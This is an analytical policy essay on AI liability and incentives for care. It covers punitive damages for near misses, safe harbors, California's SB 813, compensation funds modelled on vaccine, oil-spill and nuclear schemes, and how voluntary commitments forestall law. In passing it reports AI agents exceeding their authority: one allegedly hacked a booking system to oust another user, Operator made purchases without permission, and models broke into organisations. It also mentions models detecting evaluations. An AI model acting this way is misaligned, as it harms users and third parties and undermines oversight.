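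Charging developers for near misses can make their expected payments match the expected harm only if near misses are common enough. Suppose a catastrophe would do $10 trillion of harm and a court can collect at most $100 billion per case. If there were 100 near misses for every catastrophe, charging the developer $100 billion for each would make its expected payments equal to the expected harm. If there were only ten, it would expect to pay a tenth of the expected harm, which in the earlier example was too little to induce any care. Weil makes the same point with 1,000 near misses and with ten, and says that if near misses prove rare, governments may need a backstop such as compulsory approval before release.

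The breakouts of 2026 suggest that AI near misses are not very rare. But most of them did little damage that a court could compensate, and punitive damages normally require a victim who sues and wins. Most claims settle before a court rules. A jury would also have to estimate the cost of a disaster that did not happen, and Weil concedes that researchers still need to develop ways of doing this. The proposal could also make companies much less candid about near misses, because a company that might owe $100 billion for one has a strong reason to hide it. The proposal would therefore need to be combined with a reporting duty.

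Van der Merwe and colleagues, who were not replying to this proposal, would choose administrative regulation over liability if they had to pick one. A regulator can demand precautions before anyone is hurt, even from a company that could not pay for the disaster they would prevent. Weil objects that no regulator knows which precautions would make frontier AI safe, short of banning models above some level of capability. In his view, developers know more, so the law should give them a reason to use that knowledge.

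His objection is strongest against detailed technical rules. A regulator can require a company to test its model and show outsiders the results without knowing how to build a safe one. The case for regulation is stronger for the largest catastrophes, since liability can deter them only through a long run of near misses. For harms a company can pay for, liability has the advantage of encouraging precautions that no official has thought of. Both sides would keep some liability and some regulation.

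### AI liability law in 2026

American courts have not adopted strict liability for frontier AI. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, says in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* that courts probably won't do so under current law if they see AI as socially useful. Plaintiffs would then have to show that a developer was careless in testing, releasing or monitoring its model, which is difficult while the industry is still working out what reasonable care involves. Calo adds that negligence law can still push companies towards better testing, as it has in computer security.

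According to Axios, OpenAI faced a dozen lawsuits by August 2026, with allegations that ChatGPT had contributed to deaths and mental distress. Patients had also sued health insurers, claiming that AI systems wrongly denied them care. These cases concern harm to individuals rather than catastrophes, but they may give judges their first chance to decide what a developer owes the people its products affect. More than a dozen state attorneys general had asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the attack on Hugging Face, which could lead to claims under existing consumer-protection, privacy or computer-crime laws.

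AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf, make it harder to decide who should pay for harm. Axios describes an Australian who asked his agent to get him into a full fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed somebody else. The user, the company that built the agent and the developer of the underlying model might each blame the others. A California measure, *AB 316* (text on GovBuddy), bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation or argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

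States may differ on whether to allow claims that a developer failed to guard against misuse. Van der Merwe and colleagues expect many courts to hear these claims, since the industry has warned of misuse. But some courts have protected gun makers from liability for foreseeable crimes, and they could do the same for AI developers.

The European Union abandoned a proposed AI Liability Directive in early 2025, as Kierans and colleagues note. But a separate product-liability directive, due to take effect in December 2026, will make it easier for people to claim compensation for harm from defective commercial AI software.

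### Tax credits, contracts and medals

If American legislators will not strengthen liability or regulation, they might still pay for safety. *Catalytic Regulation* (Yonathan Arbel, 2026) proposes rewards for use during what Arbel calls a regulatory drought. He does not want them to replace other rules, and he hopes they will help discover practices that later laws could require. But where those laws are missing, the rewards would have to supply the incentive alone.

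The first reward is a tax credit for safety research, modelled on the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which gave drug companies a credit for working on rare diseases. Those companies already had plenty of money, and the credit changed what they spent it on. Arbel sees the same problem of priorities at AI companies. He writes that OpenAI promised its safety team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured but later left the team with 1 to 2 per cent.

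A credit of this kind resembles the subsidy in the example but covers less. A company can claim for researchers' salaries and computing time, but it would have much more trouble claiming for revenue lost by delaying a launch or turning away a dangerous customer. Those two precautions may be the most important kinds of care, and liability gives the company a reason to bear their costs too.

Safety research is also hard to tell from other research, because models often score better on safety tests simply by becoming more capable. Arbel replies that developers already have every incentive to invest in capabilities, so scheming for a modest subsidy would be irrational. This may deter a company from diverting the money, but the company can easily relabel work it would have done anyway and claim the credit for it. The credit is then a lump sum that does not change how much care the company takes.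 Arbel and a co-author have designed audits to catch such claims.

Other rewards would go to buyers. Customers might get a tax credit of, for example, 10 per cent when they use an AI service that has passed a safety certification. This would also give foreign developers a reason to qualify, as American energy-efficiency standards led Korean and Japanese manufacturers to redesign their products. Government agencies could also favour certified companies when they award contracts. Both measures are closer to the reward that worked at q = 0, because a company gets nothing until it qualifies. They also depend on a good test. Arbel would have certifiers examine resistance to deception, among other things, which is harder when a model can detect that it is being tested.

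Arbel adds medals and public rankings, since researchers compete for status. He cites an American workplace-safety scheme whose members earn a flag for the worksite and have injury rates about half the average for their industries, though this may be because safer workplaces are more likely to join. His main example is Volvo, which made the three-point seat belt standard in 1959 and shared the design. Federal law did not require seat belts in new cars until 1968, and three-point belts took decades to become universal even though other carmakers could use the design.

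### Protection for developers who accept certification

A government can also reward care by promising that a careful company will not have to pay damages. Dean Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a safe harbor of this kind:

1. A government commission licenses several private bodies to write safety standards.
2. A developer chooses whether to join one, which certifies it and audits it every year.
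3. While certified, the developer owes no damages in tort when other people misuse its models.
4. It loses the protection if it is reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or if it stops complying.

The developer would remain liable for its own accidents, such as a model that escaped during testing and defrauded people. Ball compares misuse to crimes committed by telephone. A victim of telephone fraud cannot sue the phone company, and Ball thinks a developer should not be liable for everything people do with artificial intelligence. He also fears that judges and juries without expertise would set the first standards, one odd case at a time, and that a single bad ruling could set American developers back by months in their competition with China.

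The comparison with utilities supports Ball's proposal less than it seems to. Ball says that many of the industries with such protection are among the most heavily regulated in America. Those industries accepted binding duties to the public in return, whereas a developer could decline certification. A developer that declined would remain open to lawsuits, so companies would have a reason to join only if they already feared being sued.

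The numerical example gives the safe harbor some support. Suppose certification removes all liability, which is more than Ball proposes. At q = 0.2 the firm's expected cost without certification is 17, so it would accept a standard that required 16 of care. Its spending on care would rise from 7 to 16, and expected harm would fall from 50 to about 20. Accident victims would receive nothing, where before they recovered a fifth, but there would be far fewer of them.

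Lax standards have the opposite effect where liability is strong. A firm with q = 1 would accept a standard that required only 5 of care, cutting its spending from 23 to 5 and raising expected harm from 10 to about 61. Whether a safe harbor reduces harm therefore depends on the quality of the standard. Weil and Arnold oppose a safe harbor that rewards light measures such as transparency and outside verification, since companies would have much less reason to take other precautions. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that safety practices might stop improving while the field is still young.

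Private certifiers might compete for clients by lowering their standards. To discourage this, Ball would let the commission revoke a negligent certifier's licence, which would end legal protection for all its clients. A careful developer would then avoid a certifier known to be lenient, because another client's disaster could expose the developer to lawsuits. But if one certifier covered most of the leading developers, officials might hesitate to remove protection from all of them over one company's failure.

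### What was left of the safe harbor in California

California legislators considered an even broader protection in 2025. The bill's sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become a certifier itself, and Ball was a fellow there. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), certifying an AI product would have given both its developer and companies that used it a complete defence against claims for injury or property damage, unless the defendant had acted intentionally. The committee imagined a firm that put certified self-driving software into its cars despite noticing serious safety problems. If one of the cars killed a pedestrian, the family could not have recovered damages from either the firm or the developer.

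Trial lawyers and consumer advocates opposed the bill. So did two business groups that might have been expected to welcome the immunity, the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, which objected to the bill's vague terms and to the exclusion of industry from the certifying bodies. Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, agreed to weaken the immunity in April 2025, and the final law does not include it.

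| Version of SB 813 | Effect of certification or an audit on a lawsuit over harm |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | Complete defence, except for intentional misconduct |
| Amendments agreed in April 2025 | Court presumes that the developer took due care until the victim produces evidence against it |
| June 2026 | No protection |
| Signed on 9 September 2026 | An audit counts as evidence but does not decide the case |

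The June entry follows the summary in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). The June version of the bill would have created a state commission to write safety standards. Amendments on 24 August removed the commission too, which BSA, a software trade group, welcomed. The Assembly then passed the bill 67 to 6 (LegiScan, *CA SB813*, 2026).

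The signed text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations", auditors with recognised expertise in AI risk. Developers do not have to hire one. If a developer does and is later sued over harm, the fact that it was audited to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. This changes little, because courts could already consider good safety practices. The companies being assessed may also pay the auditors, as long as the fee does not depend on the result, so the law still lets auditors depend on their clients, which did so much damage in Gujarat.

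Sen. Jerry McNerney's office calls the law a voluntary framework in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. A developer might still want an audit to reassure customers, and the California Senate Judiciary Committee had suggested that this could be enough incentive. The developer might also want evidence for a future trial, but that is worth paying for only if it thinks a victim could win.

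## Compensation funds in place of lawsuits

The first version of California's SB 813 would have stopped most injured people from suing a certified developer and given them nothing in return. A compensation fund could at least have given them money. Of the four jobs of accountability, compensating victims looks like the one a donation can do best, since a victim who won in court would also have received money. A fund might also pay sooner than a lawsuit would, and it could pay people who cannot prove that a company was careless.

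### How a fund works

Whoever sets up a compensation fund has to decide who pays in, how much they pay, who may claim, what claimants must prove and whether they give up the right to sue. The US Congress settled these questions for vaccine injuries in 1986, and the Congressional Research Service's *The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program and the Office of Special Masters* (2026) explains the rules. A tax of 75 cents on each dose of a covered vaccine pays for the program. Anyone who believes that one of 16 covered vaccines injured them can file a claim, and so can the families of people who died.

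A claimant must show that the vaccine more likely than not caused her injury, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The regulations make causation easier to show for known side effects through a table that lists injuries for each vaccine and the period in which each one normally appears. If her injury is on the table and began within that period, the law presumes that the vaccine caused it unless the government proves another cause. For any other injury, she needs a medical theory that links it to the vaccine, a logical sequence of cause and effect, and suitable timing.

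A court officer called a special master decides the claim. An award can cover medical care, lost earnings, and pain and suffering. For a death, the estate receives $250,000. The claimant can take the money and give up her right to sue, or refuse it and go to court. She generally has to go through the programme before she can sue for more than $1,000, and even in court she usually cannot recover damages for unavoidable side effects.

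*Data & Statistics* (2026), a report by HRSA, the federal agency that reviews the medical records, shows that by 1 August 2026 the programme had decided 26,670 claims and compensated almost exactly half. Claimants had received $5.02 billion and lawyers a further $650 million. Some of the lawyers' money was for failed claims, because the fund can pay a losing claimant's lawyer if the claim was honest and reasonable, so people risk little by filing one. But a claim takes two to three years on average, and the law allows only eight special masters to decide them. In September 2025, more than 3,400 claims were waiting.

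The tax rate shows how much a fund depends on good data. Manufacturers distributed 5.65 billion doses between 2006 and 2024, and 11,050 people who filed in those years received compensation, or about two for every million doses. (HRSA's summary gives about one, but its figures work out to 1.96.) The average award over the programme's life is about $378,000, so the $750,000 in tax from a million doses pays for roughly two awards, before lawyers' fees.

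People injured by COVID-19 vaccines have to use a separate federal programme, and they have done much worse. HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026) shows that by June 2026 the programme had decided 8,004 claims and found 149 eligible for compensation, less than 2 per cent. Its claims may have been weaker, but a fund can evidently exist for years and pay almost nobody.

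### Promises by tanker owners

In 1967 the tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground off England, and Britain and France sued its owner for $22 million. According to a news report in the Congressional Record, the owner argued that maritime law limited its liability to $4.2 million, a sum based on the ship's weight. Britain detained a sister ship when it stopped at Singapore for supplies, which few fishermen could have managed, and the owner posted a $7.2 million bond to get it back. The two sides later settled for the same amount.

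The shipping and oil industries responded with two voluntary schemes. Under TOVALOP, which began in October 1969, tanker owners promised to clean up their own spills or compensate governments that did so. CRISTAL followed in January 1971 and used oil companies' money to top up payments that fell short. A conference paper from the tanker owners' federation, *TOVALOP/CRISTAL. where we are and where we are going* (1977), reported that TOVALOP covered 98 per cent of the "Free World" tanker fleet. About 100 spills in six years could have qualified for CRISTAL, but in most cases other sources had already paid enough. The federation was describing its own members' scheme, so it had a reason to present it favourably.

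In June 1978 the members aligned both schemes with an international treaty on liability for oil pollution, as Bessemer Clark explains in *The Future of Tovalop*. Victims in countries that had not joined the treaty could then expect terms much like the treaty's.

TOVALOP, a voluntary agreement among tanker owners to pay for oil spills, came closer to replacing a legal duty than any promise by AI developers has. Almost every tanker owner took part, they agreed to pay before anyone knew whose ship would spill, and the agreement lasted 27 years. It probably helped that people can see an oil spill and can often find the ship responsible.

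Even so, victims had weak protection. Under the *Contract Regarding A Supplement To Tanker Liability For Oil Pollution*, CRISTAL had obligations "solely to the Oil Company Parties", so a fisherman whose claim it refused had no rights under the contract. The contract also covered only accidents up to noon on 20 February 1997.

The members let both schemes lapse on that day because the treaty covered more and more countries. Knott (1997), in *Hole appears in tanker spill cover*, reported that TOVALOP still included 97 per cent of the world's tanker tonnage and that CRISTAL covered 80 per cent of bulk cargoes. But only 97 of the 155 countries in the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, had adopted the treaty. The insurer Sedgwick warned that after a spill in one of the other countries, the owner might "walk away" and leave the state to pursue "a worthless wrecked tanker"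 and a company with no assets. The United States had its own law, but fishermen in countries such as Angola and Argentina, which had not signed the treaty, lost the protection the schemes had given them.

### Donations after Rana Plaza

Unlike the tanker owners, the Western brands that bought clothes from factories in the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh had not promised compensation before it collapsed in April 2013. The collapse killed 1,138 workers and injured more than 2,000, according to TUAC's *Rana Plaza Compensation Fund finally reaches $30 million target* (2015), a notice by an international trade-union body. In January 2014 the International Labour Organization (ILO), a UN agency, opened a fund for voluntary donations with a target of $30 million.

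The Rana Plaza fund based its target on the victims' losses, but no rule determined how much each company should contribute. Donors could keep their gifts secret, according to the Clean Clothes Campaign's *Rana Plaza*. In early 2015 the fund was $9 million short, and the campaign asked governments to press companies for the rest in its briefing *Compensating the Victims of Rana Plaza*. By the second anniversary of the collapse, the fund had raised over $27 million and paid more than 2,800 claimants 70 per cent of their awards, according to UN News' *UN-backed fund reaches $30 million target to compensate victims* (2015). A large anonymous donation covered the remainder in June 2015, 25 months after the collapse.

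In *WE WON!! Rana Plaza workers get compensation*, the Clean Clothes Campaign says that more than a million consumers had joined actions against the brands, and that this forced many brands to pay. It is hard to think of another reason why the money came in so slowly and then arrived in full, although the group has an interest in crediting campaigns. A fund for an accident that attracted less attention might have raised much less.

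The vaccine programme takes about as long to decide a claim, but it has the money to pay once it does. The larger difference is in deterrence. A brand choosing a supplier in 2012 had no reason to expect that it would have to pay if the building collapsed, because it could decide afterwards how much to give the fund, if anything.

### When the law makes companies pay

The treaties that replaced TOVALOP and CRISTAL kept the split between shipowners and oil companies and required both to pay. *Oil Spill Compensation* (2007), an industry guide from IPIECA/ITOPF, explains that the owner of a tanker is strictly liable for a spill up to a limit that depends on the ship's size. Owners must have insurance or other security for any tanker that carries more than 2,000 tonnes of oil. An international fund pays compensation above the owner's limit. It collects the money from companies in its member countries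 that receive more than 150,000 tonnes of oil a year by sea, in proportion to how much they receive. The fund can pay even when nobody can identify the ship, as long as the oil came from a tanker.

American nuclear operators have a similar arrangement under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Congress capped each operator's liability for an accident, which helped attract private investment, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's fact sheet *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. Each plant must have $500 million of insurance. If an accident costs more, the operators of all large reactors share the excess equally, up to about $158 million for each of 95 reactors, or $15 billion in total (Congressional Research Service, 2025). Adding the first $500 million and a possible 5 per cent surcharge mentioned in the U.S. Senate's *Senate Report 109-99* brings the total to about $16.3 billion.

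Europe's Paris Convention on nuclear accidents also divides the cost into layers. The minimum sums listed for it in the table come from *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026).

| Layer | Oil spill from a tanker (2007 figures) | US nuclear accident | Nuclear accident under the Paris Convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Tanker owner's insurer, up to about $135 million | Operator's own insurance, $500 million | Operator's private insurance, at least €700 million |
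| Second | Companies that receive oil, up to a total of about $306 million | Operators of all large reactors, up to about $158 million per reactor | State-backed cover, at least €500 million |
| Third | Oil receivers in countries that chose extra cover, up to a total of about $1 billion | No fixed sum; Congress decides what to do | Member countries together, at least €300 million |

The American scheme is weakest for accidents that cost more than its $16 billion limit. The Act says that Congress will then "thoroughly review" the accident and do what is necessary to compensate the public fully. The public again depends on a promise for costs above the limit, because no victim could make a future Congress vote the money.

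The vaccine tax and the reactor payments are exchanges that Congress made by law, not acts of industry generosity toward victims. Under the text on OpenJurist, an archive of American law, the nuclear regulator "shall require" operators to join the shared plan. In return, nuclear operators got a limit on what they could owe, and vaccine makers got protection from most lawsuits, because Congress feared that the suits would cause shortages. The public gave up part of its right to sue in exchange for funds that the companies cannot leave.

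If a frontier developer gave $1 billion to a fund for victims of AI, it would be making a gift. If it asked for immunity in return, it would be proposing an exchange like these two, and only a legislature or Congress could agree to it. Legislators would then have to decide whether $1 billion was a fair price for taking away victims' right to sue.

Neither arrangement is a strong deterrent. A vaccine maker pays the same 75 cents however safe its product is, and a careful reactor operator owes as much as a careless one when another operator's reactor has an accident. But the federal government licenses vaccines and reactors before anyone uses them, so the funds are not the only incentive for companies to be careful. Developers can release frontier models in the United States without a licence, so replacing AI lawsuits with a fund would remove a deterrent in a field with fewer other safeguards.

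Voluntary payments can still complement the treaties. Since 2006, shipowners have agreed to pay half the cost of the third layer of compensation for oil spills, and more of the cost of spills from small tankers, so that oil companies do not bear too much of the cost. These agreements divide the cost between the two industries, and victims have a legal claim with or without them.

### Sharing the bill for an AI catastrophe

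In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Friedman (2025) proposes that when one developer cannot fully pay for a catastrophe it caused, the other frontier developers should have to cover the rest. The proposal is based on the American system for failed insurers, in which the surviving insurers in a state pay the customers of one that has gone bankrupt.

Suppose a developer causes $300 billion of harm and can pay only $100 billion. Four other developers would owe the remaining $200 billion. If they split it equally, as reactor operators do, each would owe $50 billion. Friedman would instead set the shares by risk. Developers with risk scores of 4, 3, 2 and 1 would then owe $80 billion, $60 billion, $40 billion and $20 billion.

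A compensation fund would clearly help victims, at least if the damage were small enough for the industry to cover. Friedman notes that Hurricane Katrina did about $125 billion of damage and that one estimate puts the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at $16 trillion. Several large technology companies could together pay for damage on the scale of the hurricane, but the whole industry probably could not pay for damage on the scale of the pandemic.

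A fund's effect on deterrence depends on when developers start sharing losses. If five developers shared every loss equally from the first dollar, each would bear only a fifth of the harm it caused, which in the earlier numerical example cut a firm's spending on care from 23 to 7. Friedman mainly proposes making the responsible company pay until it has nothing left, so that it has as much to lose as it does now. A developer with few assets would still have too little incentive to take care, because somebody else would pay whatever it could not.

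Friedman is tempted to allow an exception, though. Letting a developer go bankrupt could be a mistake if it was close to a major safety breakthrough, or if a less scrupulous company might buy what was left. The other developers could then start sharing the cost earlier, perhaps by lending the money. But every developer in trouble would argue, some of them sincerely, that it deserved the exception.

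Scaling contributions to risk answers the complaint that all firms pay alike, but only to the extent that the formula tracks risk. Friedman suggests using computing power, the number of parameters in a model (the adjustable values it learns in training) and revenue from AI, all of which measure a developer's size. A company that doubles the time it spends on testing has the same computing power and number of parameters, so it would owe the same share. It could reduce its share by training a smaller model, which might also be worth encouraging. But to reward testing and safeguards, the formula would need a reliable measure of them, which is more likely to come from compulsory audits like those in Illinois than from the companies' own reports.

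The more original part of Friedman's argument is that the plan would give each developer a financial stake in its rivals' conduct. At present a developer gains little when a competitor becomes safer, which is one reason companies underfund shared research. Under the plan, developers might share tools for keeping AI under control, negotiate common safety practices or insure one another, as large American law firms do. Friedman even considers the remaining temptation to be reckless useful, because it would lead each company to watch its rivals more closely.

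Developers may find it hard to monitor one another. A developer cannot inspect a competitor's laboratory without permission, and the competitor has commercial reasons to refuse. The companies would need contracts that allowed inspection, and Friedman suggests an exemption from competition law to protect such agreements. The developers least willing to admit outsiders might not sign. Under a statute, they would still owe their share of the compensation for a rival's catastrophe, so they might want the statute's rules to be strict.

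The plan can cover damages that a liable developer cannot pay, but it does not help victims whose harm nobody can trace to one model. The other companies owe nothing until a court has found one developer liable and that developer has run out of money or met some other trigger. Friedman accepts that the plan will have little effect if courts rarely find developers liable.

### No-fault payments for harm by AI agents

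Most people harmed by AI will suffer losses much smaller than a catastrophe. In February 2025, OpenAI's agent Operator spent $31.43 of a *Washington Post* reporter's money on eggs without his permission, a loss too small to justify hiring a lawyer. Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, a report by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, considers no-fault schemes for losses of this kind. Under such a scheme, a fund would check that the loss happened and fell into a covered category, then pay according to a published schedule, without having to investigate whether the developer had been careless.

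Haykel suggests starting with a narrow trial, such as unauthorised payments above some minimum by agents that handle people's finances. Starting narrow makes sense because there is little data for setting contributions. The vaccine programme has decades of records on doses and injuries, but nobody knows how many losses a million tasks by AI agents will cause, or how large they will be. If contributions are too low, the fund runs out, and if they are too high, careful companies overpay. Haykel thinks a federal incident reporting programme could supply the figures, so the fund would work better if companies had a duty to report incidents.

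A voluntary scheme would also give the developers with the safest agents a reason to leave, because they would be paying for their competitors' mistakes. If they left, contributions would rise for the remaining companies, and the next-safest would leave too. TOVALOP avoided this for 27 years, but its members ran similar ships and faced similar accidents, whereas AI agents differ much more. A law requiring every developer to contribute would prevent these departures.

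A compensation fund could cover some harm that nobody can trace to a particular company. The international fund for oil spills can pay claimants who cannot name the ship if they show that the oil came from a tanker. An AI fund could likewise pay a victim whose bank login was stolen, without knowing which company's model the thief used, though the victim would still have to show that the thief used AI. A table of presumptions like the one for vaccines might help with agents, for example by presuming that an agent made any unexplained payment in the hour after it got access to an account, but it would do little for ordinary fraud.

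No-fault payments also reduce deterrence if everyone pays into the fund and the company responsible pays no more than the rest. Haykel's best remedy comes from the US Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund, which compensates victims when the polluter cannot or will not pay and then tries to recover the cost from the polluter. A similar fund for AI agents could have paid Hugging Face's repair bill last July without deciding whether OpenAI was careless, and then claimed the money back from OpenAI. The fund would need a legal right to that money, because otherwise OpenAI could refuse to pay.

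Without a compensation fund, organisations that AI models broke into in 2026 can ask the models' developers for payment or sue them under existing law. A developer that settles with one of these organisations does not have to mention the settlement in a Californian incident report.

A hybrid fund can pay a victim quickly and then recover the money from the company that caused the harm, provided it can trace the harm to that company. It can compensate victims of untraceable harm out of everyone's contributions, but this gives companies no reason to prevent harm that nobody will connect with them. Rules that require developers to keep records of what their agents do would make more harm traceable.

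### Compensation across borders

Tran is concerned with people whom national courts may not be able to help. In one example, a company in South-East Asia builds a medical chatbot on a free model from an American developer such as Meta, and the chatbot gives patients false information. The patients may be able to sue the local company, but it may be small, and the law on the American developer's responsibility is unsettled. A national fund might not help either if the country has little money and few insurers.

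There is a precedent for paying such people without a lawsuit. During the COVID-19 pandemic, international bodies set up no-fault schemes for vaccine injuries that covered people even in conflict zones and countries with weak courts. Tran uses these schemes and the nuclear treaties as models, and expects a workable system for AI to combine strict liability, pooled funds, clear rules on who must pay, and risk-sharing between countries. But Tran deliberately does not design an institution, so the paper's ideas are hard to test in detail.

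Pooled funds are the option best suited to harm that is delayed or hard to trace. Delayed harm is difficult to handle even in nuclear law. Under the Paris Convention, people generally have ten years to claim for property damage and, in many countries, 30 years for personal injury, because radiation can take decades to make someone ill. Some harms from AI, such as the slow effects of a biased system, might have no clear date. A fund would need to define an AI incident before it could decide when one had happened.

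The nuclear treaties avoid disputes about who should pay by directing every claim to the reactor's operator. Germany and Austria objected to this during the drafting of the Paris Convention, partly because a negligent supplier could escape responsibility. The choice is harder for AI because there may be no obvious operator. In the chatbot example, directing claims to the local company would spare the richest firm involved and might ruin the poorest, while directing them to the American developer would make it pay for harm caused by changes it never saw. Tran thinks the problem may be nearly impossible to solve in practice.

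A global fund could also weaken deterrence if governments financed it, as some have begun to do for climate damage, because taxpayers would cover the losses while developers kept the profits. Tran finds plenty of academic support for no-fault compensation but much less for making the state pay for all of it, except where a government is deeply involved in the risky activity or benefits directly from it. Contributions scaled to each developer's risk would put more of the cost on the industry. However, a country would need some power over companies based abroad to collect these contributions, and the countries with the weakest courts are the least likely to have it.

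## How voluntary contributions affect whether laws are passed

The public and legislators may conclude that a law is less urgent when they hear that AI companies have set up a compensation fund or that outside evaluators now work in the companies' offices. Forestalling means acting voluntarily so that a binding law becomes less likely, later or weaker. It need not harm anyone. If companies volunteer most of what a law would have required, the public may get nearly as much protection with much less conflict.

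### A bargain between companies and campaigners

The best-known version of this argument comes from environmental policy. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) compares companies trying to prevent a new law to an established company that keeps a competitor out of its market by making entry unprofitable. Getting a law passed takes time and money, so companies can deter the public from trying by voluntarily making people better off, which leaves them too little to gain from a law.

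Suppose a law would give the public 10 units of protection, and campaigning for it would cost the equivalent of 3. If companies do nothing, people campaign and end up with 10 − 3 = 7. If companies volunteer 4 units, the law would add 6, so people still campaign. If companies volunteer 7, the law would add only 3, which is what the campaign costs, so people no longer have a reason to campaign.

A law would provide 10 units, but campaigning for it would cost the equivalent of 3, so the public would end up with the same 7 units that the companies offer voluntarily. If each unit costs the companies $10 million, they pay $70 million by contributing instead of $100 million under the law. The companies save money and the public is no worse off, which is the best argument for accepting contributions in place of a law.

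Maxwell and colleagues tested the idea on toxic chemical releases, using conservation group membership to measure how likely regulation was. Companies cut their releases as membership rose. That fits the model, although members may also put pressure on companies as customers and neighbours.

### How the bargain can fail

If companies announce 7 but deliver 2, and nobody can tell, the campaign never starts and the public gets 2 when it could have had 7. Honest companies can suffer too, because once people learn to discount what companies claim, a company that delivers 7 but cannot prove it will face the campaign anyway. This is a practical worry for AI, since researchers who checked the 2023 White House commitments could confirm only about half of what they looked for.

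Voluntary contributions also have to last. While campaigners stay organised, companies cannot contribute less than 7 without making a campaign worthwhile again. But organisers find other jobs and journalists move on to other stories. If restarting the campaign would cost 6 instead of 3, companies can reduce their contribution to 4 and still face no campaign. A legislature can also weaken a law, but companies have to persuade it first.

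The example also makes an unstated assumption about time. A campaign is mostly a one-off expense, but a law can protect people for years. If the law provides 10 units a year for five years, a campaign that costs 3 units is worth running unless companies volunteer at least 9.4 units a year. Campaigners who look only one year ahead will accept 7 units.

A further problem, which may be the most serious one for AI, is that the people who pay for a campaign get only part of the benefit. Suppose a law is worth 10 units, of which 4 go to the members of a campaign group and 6 to strangers, and the campaign costs the members 3. If companies do nothing, the members campaign, because their benefit exceeds their cost. If companies volunteer 2.5 units, the law would add only 7.5. The members' share of that is 3, which no longer exceeds the cost, so they stop. The public as a whole is left with 2.5 units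 instead of 7 (the law's 10 minus the campaign's 3). An AI catastrophe could hurt many people outside the groups that lobby in Sacramento, but companies need to volunteer only enough to keep those groups from campaigning.

### Why the threat of a law has to be credible

So far we have assumed that a campaign always succeeds, but real bills often fail, and companies know it. If a campaign succeeds with probability p, and companies keep up their voluntary effort whatever happens, the smallest effort that stops the campaign is 10 − 3/p.

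| Chance that a campaign succeeds | Voluntary effort that stops it | What the public could expect from campaigning against companies that do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 7 | 7 |
| 75% | 6 | 4.5 |
| 50% | 4 | 2 |
| 30% | 0 | 0 |

In every row, the public does at least as well by accepting the voluntary effort as by campaigning. But its protection shrinks as the threat weakens, and in the last row it gets none. Doing no worse than campaigning is a low standard if a campaign would probably fail.

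Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, reach a similar result in a different way. In their model, a regulator and a polluter negotiate an agreement, and if the talks fail, the legislature may impose a law. With a single polluter, there is always an agreement that suits both sides. How much the polluter cuts pollution depends on how likely the law is. When the law is likely enough, the agreement can achieve the ideal reduction, though Segerson and Miceli stress that this is not guaranteed.

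Lobbying against regulation can therefore reduce how much companies do voluntarily. Suppose it lowers the chance of a law from 75 to 50 per cent. In the table, the companies can then cut their effort from 6 units to 4, saving $20 million at $10 million a unit. The lobbying removes their reason to do more, even if they are sincerely proud of their safety programmes.

Segerson and Miceli find that free-riding can make an agreement less likely when several companies are involved. For example, five equal companies might each have to provide 2 units under the law, but be able to stop the campaign for it by volunteering 1.4 units each, or 7 in total. Four of them could also provide all 7 units at 1.75 each, which is still less than the law would require, and the fifth would then contribute nothing. Since each company would prefer to be the fifth, they may fail to agree on which one it is and volunteer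 too little to prevent the law. Even if they do agree, the company that contributes nothing may well be the one the law was most needed for.

*Private Politics and Public Regulation*, which also models boycotts, finds that self-regulation saves the cost of administering rules but leads to delays. A delay might be acceptable for slow-moving pollution, but two years could span several generations of AI models.

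### What experiments show about support for laws

The models assume that people want a law less once companies have acted. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) tested this in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, using experiments on how voters, activists and government officials responded to companies' voluntary environmental programmes. The conservation organisation Audubon helped them reach the activists.

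Fairly modest programmes made voters, officials and activists less inclined to seek much stricter government rules. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined. Because these were experiments, they show that the programmes caused the change in opinion, which is hard to show by studying real legislation. Officials and activists reacted as voters did, although one might expect people who work on a subject to be harder to reassure.

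The experiments measured what people wanted, though, and a legislature may ignore that. They also do not show that anyone was fooled, since it is sensible to want less from a law if companies have already dealt with part of the problem. People may still have given up more than the programme was worth to them, but the size of the shift in opinion does not show whether they did.

If the same is true of AI, an accord signed by every frontier developer would weaken support for a law more than the 2026 White House accord, which Amazon and Microsoft did not sign. Companies that want to avoid regulation would then have a reason to recruit reluctant developers. This would be good for safety if the recruits kept their promises.

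Public support for a law could also rise after companies voluntarily adopt what it would require. Dana and Nadler (2019) give this as a competing hypothesis in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, which reports two studies of practices such as cage-free eggs. One plausible reason is that once several large companies do something without going bankrupt, their competitors find it harder to argue that it can't be done.

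### Grants and the advice that regulators receive

Donations might also influence laws by changing what officials hear. When an American federal agency proposes a rule, it must invite public comments and consider them. Officials expect a company to defend its own interests, and they may give more weight to a charity or research group that seems to have no stake.

Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2021), in *Hall of Mirrors*, examined whether companies' grants affect those comments. They matched the giving of corporate foundations to comments that 892 large companies and 11,002 non-profits had filed between 2003 and 2016. They found three patterns:

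- In the year after a company's foundation gave to a non-profit, the two were 76 per cent more likely to comment on the same rule.
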